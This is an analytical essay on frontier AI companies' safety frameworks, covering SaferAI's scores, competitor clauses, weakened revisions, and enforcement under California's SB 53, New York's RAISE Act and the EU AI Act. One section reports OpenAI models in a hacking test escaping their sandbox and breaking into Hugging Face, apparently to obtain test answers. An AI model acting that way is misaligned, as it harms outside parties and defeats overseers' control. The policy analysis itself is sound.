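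The main study of capture in AI policy, a 2024 study by Kevin Wei and colleagues associated with the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 17 experts about American policy. Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, 13 by advocacy and 10 through their hold on academic research. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The counts show which channels informed people thought important in 2024, but they do not measure how much any text changed. The study also predates both California's law and the final European Code.

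Agenda-setting fits what happened next. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European rules. By the time the Code's chairs began work, companies had established the basic pattern of capability thresholds, matching safeguards and published reports. Companies can influence a law this way without lobbying for any clause in it. A resemblance between the frameworks and the rules is not always a sign of capture, though, because METR promoted the pattern partly so that regulators could borrow from it. METR also expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

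Companies also had influence over the Code because they could refuse to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened to do so before the third draft appeared. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give them enough to get their signatures. Independent drafters of any voluntary text face this pressure, because a company that dislikes the result can decline to sign. Companies did not necessarily get everything they asked for. Meta refused to sign the final Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

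### Whether outsiders would write better rules

Companies can reasonably reply that they know things a good drafter needs to know. Anthropic's first policy called for comprehensive tests at least every three months. The company later doubled the interval, explaining that the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. An outside drafter could easily have made the same mistake and taken longer to notice it. But a company that found the tests inconvenient could have offered the same explanation, and outsiders had little means of checking it.

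Outside authors do not always write stricter rules than companies do. METR's outline let a company continue its work if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would also have to admit to the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. This exception was narrower than METR's until Anthropic broadened it in the second version of its policy.

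Karnofsky now thinks the METR text overestimated how much tests would reveal. Anthropic added safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as a precaution. More than nine months later, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models would have worked badly no matter who wrote it.

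Drafters can use companies' knowledge without letting them control the text. The International AI Safety Report had reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, but Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writing team had full discretion over its content. The writers' independence was easier to maintain because the report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't need any company to sign it.

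Expertise is a better reason to let companies draft and comment on rules than to let them amend the rules. A company may well be the first to learn that a rule is not working, but it can explain the problem to someone else, who then decides whether to change the rule. Anthropic had promised to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. In July 2026 it narrowed that promise to at least 200 employees. The company is growing and the reports contain sensitive information, so the change may be sensible. But it reduces the number of people guaranteed to see the full evidence, and Anthropic could make it without the agreement of anyone outside its board.

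## Text analysis: what the frameworks commit companies to

Outsiders can hold a company to its framework until the company amends it, but only if the wording is clear enough for them to recognise a breach. The most detailed study of that wording, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It gives reasons for each of the 780 scores, with quotations where the framework offered any. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

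The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They included Siméon Campos, who called the first policies risk management done wrong, and they took their criteria from a framework that he and others published earlier in 2025. A company that does not share his view of risk management will therefore tend to score badly. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

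### How the scoring works

The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the decisions. A company receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, and 25% means it covers part of it with few details. Commitments worded as "we will" generally score higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores.

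One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, a risk tolerance for each kind of danger, meaning the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Amazon received 25%. It never states a tolerance, so the scorers inferred one from its capability thresholds, which describe abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", such as helping a non-expert to reliably produce and use a biological weapon. The scorers advised Amazon to state its tolerance separately from its thresholds, ideally as a probability and a severity. After weighting, this criterion adds about 0.6 of a percentage point, out of a possible 2.3, to Amazon's overall score of 18%.

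### The results

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
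| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, and few explain why they left others out. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and none scored above 10%. OpenAI's first framework had a workstream for this, but the company dropped it in 2025. Meta and xAI did best at explaining how harm might come about. Meta publishes threat scenarios, and xAI sets out the steps someone might take to make a biological or chemical weapon using AI.

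Companies scored lowest on the risk analysis criteria. No company stated a limit that combined the probability of harm with its severity. None scored above 10% on setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

Companies were more precise about security than about other safeguards. Amazon scored 74% for its measures against model theft, which fill nearly three pages and name specific encryption standards. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

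In governance, only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for AI risk, and only G42 had a formal risk committee of managers. OpenAI and Naver were the only companies to give a board committee a clear role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but these would check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

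A company that matched the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger promises are feasible, but it is a fairly weak one. On 16 of the criteria, the highest score belonged to a company outside the five that they regard as leading developers. A company whose models are far from any threshold can promise a lot, because it is unlikely to have to deliver soon. Taking the highest of twelve rough scores on each criterion also favors scores that were too generous.

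The researchers say that low scores may be natural in a young field, since they took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. This is a reasonable defence of low scores for risk analysis. There is no accident record from which to calculate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, and a company could raise its score by publishing a number it cannot support. The field's youth does little to excuse low scores for governance, because companies can appoint a risk officer or have their internal auditors look at AI without any new science.

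### Counting, grading and scoring

METR compared the same twelve companies' frameworks and recorded which of nine common elements each contains. It found provisions for accountability in all twelve, whereas SaferAI's median score for governance was 20%. METR also lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both development and release, but SaferAI gave it 10% for its policy on pausing. METR and SaferAI can both be right, because METR counts a condition however loosely the company has worded it.

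Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way of judging quality when only four companies had published frameworks. Their seven criteria, each graded from A to F, cover three questions:

- Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
- Is the company likely to follow it?
- Can outsiders check?

They suggested that experts could grade frameworks through a survey, rounds of discussion and revision, or an audit with access to confidential information. They did not grade any real frameworks.

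Alaga and colleagues advised against a single overall grade, because good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a framework that would not work. SaferAI's averages have this problem, since xAI scored 16% overall, close to the median, despite scoring 5% for its safeguards. Alaga and colleagues' rubric also covers whether a company can realistically do what it promises, which SaferAI's criteria do not. SaferAI gave Anthropic a joint-highest 50% for a commitment to pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

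SaferAI graded published documents, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a company can score well without keeping its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework promised to share its test results. SaferAI also did not judge whether the promised measures were any good, so a company can score well for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high.

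Other graders have ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's document was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers matters outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive but thought it required safeguards too late. The institute also found that xAI had numerical thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards.

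### Where the wording leaves room

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. A numerical limit can still be lax. In December 2025, xAI required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, before release. By June 2026, xAI had replaced this limit with a criterion that contained no number, according to Zhu.

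Discretionary wording makes a promise hard to break. Under the framework that SaferAI scored, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it could do nothing and still comply. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave xAI 50% for its pause policy, the same as OpenAI, which commits to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds. The equal score is hard to reconcile with their rule that discretionary wording scores lower, and a reader could reasonably give xAI a lower score.

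Companies also postpone the details of their safeguards. Google DeepMind describes "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations", and OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" without committing to them. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored did not define the safeguards for its next level of danger, ASL-4. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because nobody knows which safeguards will work against abilities that do not yet exist. But waiting also lets a company choose its safeguards once it knows what they will cost, and until it chooses, outsiders cannot judge whether it is prepared.

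Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their own risk management than to holding them to account. The flexibility that helps a company learn also makes it hard for a regulator or journalist to show that the company has broken a commitment.

### Competitor clauses compared

Several companies' frameworks contain clauses that make their commitments depend on what rivals do. These clauses differ in what triggers them and in how far they release the company from its commitments.

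| Company and version | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Another developer has reached the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead | Its promise to delay development as needed lapses |
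| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Another developer releases a system at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | Its model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models | Google DeepMind may count this in favour of release |
| Meta 1.1 (February 2025) | People could already carry out the attack without Meta's model | The model does not "uniquely enable" the attack, so it does not reach the critical threshold |

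The argument for such clauses is that a second company's safeguards protect few people if a rival already offers an unprotected model with the same dangerous ability, because criminals can use the rival's model instead. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has also pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

The danger is that each company's conduct becomes part of the standard for the others. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the risk by 63%.

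A fixed baseline prevents this drift, because rivals' releases cannot make the threshold harder to reach. METR quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's equivalent uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. But OpenAI's competitor clause applies to safeguards, so OpenAI could weaken the protections on a model it still counts as dangerous.

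Of these clauses, OpenAI's comes closest to being one that outsiders could check and that could support mutual restraint. A rival's release is public, and OpenAI said when it introduced the clause that it would confirm that the risk had changed before making any adjustment, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. But OpenAI would still decide for itself whether the rival's model was "High" and had comparable safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Outsiders seldom know enough about companies' unreleased models to check this, and the promise may never apply when several companies are closely matched.

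### One clause, phrase by phrase

Meta published version 2 of its framework in April 2026. For models at its "high" level of risk, Meta replaced the instruction "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" and noted the change in its change log. Under the new clause, which Zhu reproduces, if tests of a model without its safeguards suggest that it has crossed the high-risk threshold, Meta will release it only if it has strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk.

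| Meta's words | What an outsider could check | What an outsider could not check |
|---|---|---|
| "pre-mitigation testing suggests" | Whether Meta published tests of the model without its safeguards | Whether the testers tried hard enough or left out a worrying result |
| "crossed the high risk threshold" | How Meta describes the threshold | Whether a particular result crosses it, since the clause contains no score |
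| "we will not deploy the model externally" | Whether Meta has released the model | How Meta uses the model internally, which the clause does not restrict |
| "unless we have strong additional evidence" | Whether Meta published any such evidence | Whether unpublished evidence exists, and how strong it is |
| "sufficiently robust to adversarial attacks" | How easily outside testers can get round the safeguards after release | How much success by attackers would be too much |
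| "reduced to moderate or lower levels" | What rating Meta reports | Whether the remaining risk deserves that rating |

This clause is firmer than many. Meta wrote "will not" rather than "may", and even a suggestion of high risk triggers it. But an outsider could hardly prove a breach unless Meta had reported that the model was high-risk. If Meta rates the model as moderate from the start, the rest of the clause does not apply.

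A clause that outsiders could verify would name an independent tester and a limit. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards may succeed. If the tester succeeded more often, the company would have broken the rule. But the limit could be set at the wrong level, and the company could tailor its safeguards to the tester's methods.

### Revisions during and after the study

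xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. It also changed "would" to "may" in several places, and a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify". In September, Google DeepMind removed a figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text had given a doubling of the pace of progress as an example, while the new one refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

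Stelling and colleagues accept that some changes of this kind may reflect learning, but they found no clear justification for these. Zhu found that xAI had published no account of its revision, and that Google DeepMind's announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened". Meta changed its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number. The revised framework no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most advanced ones.

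By September 2026, six of the twelve companies had replaced the version that SaferAI scored. Zhu traced what happened to each commitment.

| Company | Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft | 1 to February 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
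| Meta | 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Naver | 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies made 230 such changes and strengthened 76 commitments. They also added 173 new commitments, so the totals are nearly even if additions count as strengthening. Neither count shows which changes mattered most, because a pause commitment and a sentence beginning "we may" each count as one. The coding also warrants some caution because language models did much of it and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

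The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gives the newest grades, found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). These grades are not comparable with SaferAI's percentages, because the index covers six subjects and frameworks are only one of them. OpenAI plans to rewrite its framework, which may soon make SaferAI's score for the company out of date too.

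## Legal analysis: when a voluntary document can be enforced

A company does not make a contract with anyone just by posting a safety policy on its website. If it later ignores the policy, an outsider needs a law under which to challenge it. Until 2026, the laws that might have applied were general ones against misleading consumers or investors, defrauding the government, or carelessly causing harm. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules for developers of the most capable models, and the two states will penalise a company for breaking its own framework.

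### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company.

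The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets no minimum level of safety. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so one that rarely uses outside assessors could presumably satisfy the law by saying so.

A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

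A company accused of making a misleading statement has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The ban on breaking a framework has no such exception, so a company that honestly misread its own policy could still be liable.

Some employees can also sue under SB 53. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation to the attorney general, and a court can order the company to stop. But the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

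California's older Unfair Competition Law may offer another way to enforce SB 53. It lets public prosecutors, and private people who have lost money, seek an injunction against an unlawful business practice. The act preserves remedies under existing law, so a plaintiff could argue that breaking a framework is such a practice. The company would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

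### The Midas Project's complaint

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

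OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

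If the case reached court, OpenAI's good faith would help it against a charge of misleading the public. A judge would have to decide what the framework meant to rule on the charge of breaking it. SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to further its purposes. That rule applies to the statute, not to a company's policy, but the attorney general could cite it against an interpretation of the framework that OpenAI published only when it released the model.

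The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of public enforcement is weak evidence that companies have complied, because an investigation can remain confidential.

### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

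A developer must report a loss of control to the state only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm must be reported if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to models that deceive their developer during a test designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The high threshold for harm better explains why the act did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

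Whether OpenAI had to report the incident is a separate question from whether it had followed its framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* stated that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outside access. OpenAI did have a sandbox, but the models found a flaw in it and escaped. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove a breach from the escape alone, because OpenAI had promised to use a sandbox, not to prevent every escape.

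### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no one can enforce it yet. The legislature first approved penalties of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeated violations. The final amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amended act as closer to California's law, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact such a law.

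| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
| Breaking the company's own framework | Ground for a penalty | Ground for a penalty | Can be evidence that the company has broken the AI Act |
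| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office for missing filings | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York requires more detail than California. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject. It also creates an office that can make further rules on reporting and publication. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with that office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, or face a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one. The filing requirement is not a licence, because the bill does not let the office refuse a company that files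 a proper statement and pays its share of the office's costs.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply whatever a company has written in its own safety framework. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider with a vague framework can still break the Act if its safeguards are inadequate.

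Signing the Code of Practice helps a company show that it meets these duties but gives it no immunity. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have the same duties and must show by other means that they comply. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code alone, though it considers commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. A restriction or withdrawal could cost a company far more than a fine. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, so completing a case in the first four months would have been unusually quick.

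### Separate documents for the law

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. The company said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the two separate and leaves SB 53's definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

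OpenAI now does much the same. When it released the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It separates its documents less cleanly than Anthropic does, because it states that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on how it decides on releases.

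Because of the separation, someone who repeated the Midas Project's complaint today would have far fewer specific commitments to cite. The Preparedness Framework lists particular safeguards against misaligned models. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers of cyber ability but attaches no particular safeguards to any of them. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to the model and its deployment.

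Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. The legal definitions are narrow and vary between jurisdictions, whereas Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A company may also want to announce an ambitious goal it might not meet. If every such goal could lead to a penalty, its lawyers would advise it to announce fewer. But under this arrangement, a company's most ambitious promises are likely to have the least legal force.

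Anthropic argued in December that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later it removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. SB 53 would not have prevented this even if the policy had been Anthropic's statutory framework. A company may weaken its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law makes the change harder to hide, but the attorney general has no power to reject the justification.

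### Vague text and its limits

A law that enforces a company's own commitments gives the company a reason to word them so that they are hard to break. In OpenAI's statutory framework, for example, the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could comply without consulting any.

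Other parts of the same document are firmer. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it will review the framework at least once every 12 months. The attorney general could easily check whether the annual review took place. But to prove that OpenAI had deployed a model with unacceptable risk, the state would have to dispute the company's own judgement of what was acceptable.

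Several provisions limit how far a company can take this. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a framework that left out thresholds or internal use altogether would be a violation. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a frontier developer says outside the statutory framework about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy on such a risk, it could be liable even though the policy is not its SB 53 framework.

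The attorney general might also argue that a voluntary policy counts as a statutory framework, whatever the company calls it. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description fairly well. Anthropic would answer that the law requires one framework and that it has named a different document as its framework. A ruling against Anthropic would restore legal force to its voluntary promises, but would also encourage every developer to rewrite its own promises more cautiously.

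Ziosi and colleagues want California to settle early, among other questions, how much detail a framework needs. SB 53 does not give the state's Office of Emergency Services a general power to specify what frameworks must contain, so California would need to win a lawsuit or pass a new statute. New York's office has broader authority to make rules, and the EU's substantive duties depend less on how a company words its framework.

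### Consumer, investor, contract and negligence law

Prosecutors and private plaintiffs have long used older laws against companies that broke published promises. Applying those laws to a frontier safety framework would be largely new.

**Consumer deception.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The closest precedent is privacy policies, which companies also once published voluntarily. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has brought cases against companies that broke them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

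Only the FTC can bring a case under the FTC Act, though states have similar laws. The FTC would have to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers. That is easy to argue when a company misuses its customers' data, but harder when it breaks a promise to test its models for biological weapons risks, because such testing mainly protects people who aren't its customers. A company that amended its policy before acting would also have a good defence, unless it had told the public that the old promise still applied.

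**Statements to investors.** Investors can sue if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something material and they lost money when the truth came out. The federal securities regulator can also bring a case. Damages depend on the investors' losses and can be very large. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders accused the company of misrepresenting its safety record, and its successor settled for $265 million.

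Courts usually dismiss claims based on general statements such as "safety is our priority". A statement that a company ran a specified test before releasing a model would be much easier to prove false. This gives companies another reason to write vaguely, but having to describe their risks to investors accurately gives them a reason to be specific.

A customer can make a safety promise enforceable by putting it in a contract. When the customer is the US government, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties under the False Claims Act. A private whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the money recovered. The defence company Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules. An AI company would face the same risk only if its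 safety promise was material to the government's decision to pay, for example because the contract required it.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore release a company from part of the state law by agreeing to terms that contradict it.

**Negligence.** An injured person can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care, and damages have no general upper limit. Courts consider industry practice when deciding what reasonable care was, but they aren't bound by it. In *T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although few tugboat owners supplied them. The judges thought a whole industry could fall short of reasonable care.

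A plaintiff could ask a developer without a framework why it omitted a precaution that its rivals took, and could cite SB 53's opening findings, which call publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". A plaintiff could also ask a developer that broke its own framework why it ignored a danger it had identified. Courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care without treating them as decisive. Admitting them can discourage a company from writing stricter rules than its competitors have.

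The plaintiff must also prove that the lapse caused the injury, which would be difficult if a criminal had used the model alongside other tools. Hugging Face would have a simpler case than most, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the intrusion. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) lists two other cases: a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a teenager's overdose death, and Florida's suit against the company. The overdose suit concerns the kind of individual harm that frontier safety frameworks mostly leave out.

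**Defences for following NIST.** Some states give companies a legal defence for following a voluntary framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers one to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's AI risk guidance or a comparable framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, contained a similar defence. These provisions reward companies for adopting NIST's framework but do not let anyone sue a company for departing from it. They also offer little assurance about catastrophic risks, because the NIST framework contains no capability thresholds.

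### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it would take 7.8 minutes to bring in enough revenue to cover the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, and 23 minutes to cover New York's maximum for a repeated violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue.

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, a 90-day breach could cost $90 million, which is less than 12 hours of Anthropic's revenue. The company might also escape detection. If it had a 10% chance of being caught and fined the $1 million maximum for one violation, its expected penalty would be $100,000.

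In the earlier worked example, a company stood to lose $2,000 million by pausing and $325 million by breaking its promise to pause. A $1 million fine, even if certain to be imposed, would raise the second figure only to $326 million, so breaking the promise would still cost far less. Real safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI said that stronger security for its training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The fine is large enough to make a company publish a document or file a report on time, since those duties cost little, but on its own it is far too small to make a company delay an important model.

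An enforcement action would harm a company beyond the fine. The attorney general could demand internal test results and messages, which might reveal other failings and help investors or injured people bring their own suits. Executives would spend time on the case, and customers that must show their own regulators that they vet suppliers might hesitate. A proven violation would also strengthen the case for a stricter law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 asks companies for so little.

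Legal duties can also strengthen the position of an employee who objects to a release. Under SB 53, the company's lawyers may have to tell the chief executive that going ahead would break the law. Some executives will take that more seriously than the size of the penalty would suggest. No public case yet shows how much difference it makes.

A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have tied some penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. A developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

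### Attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

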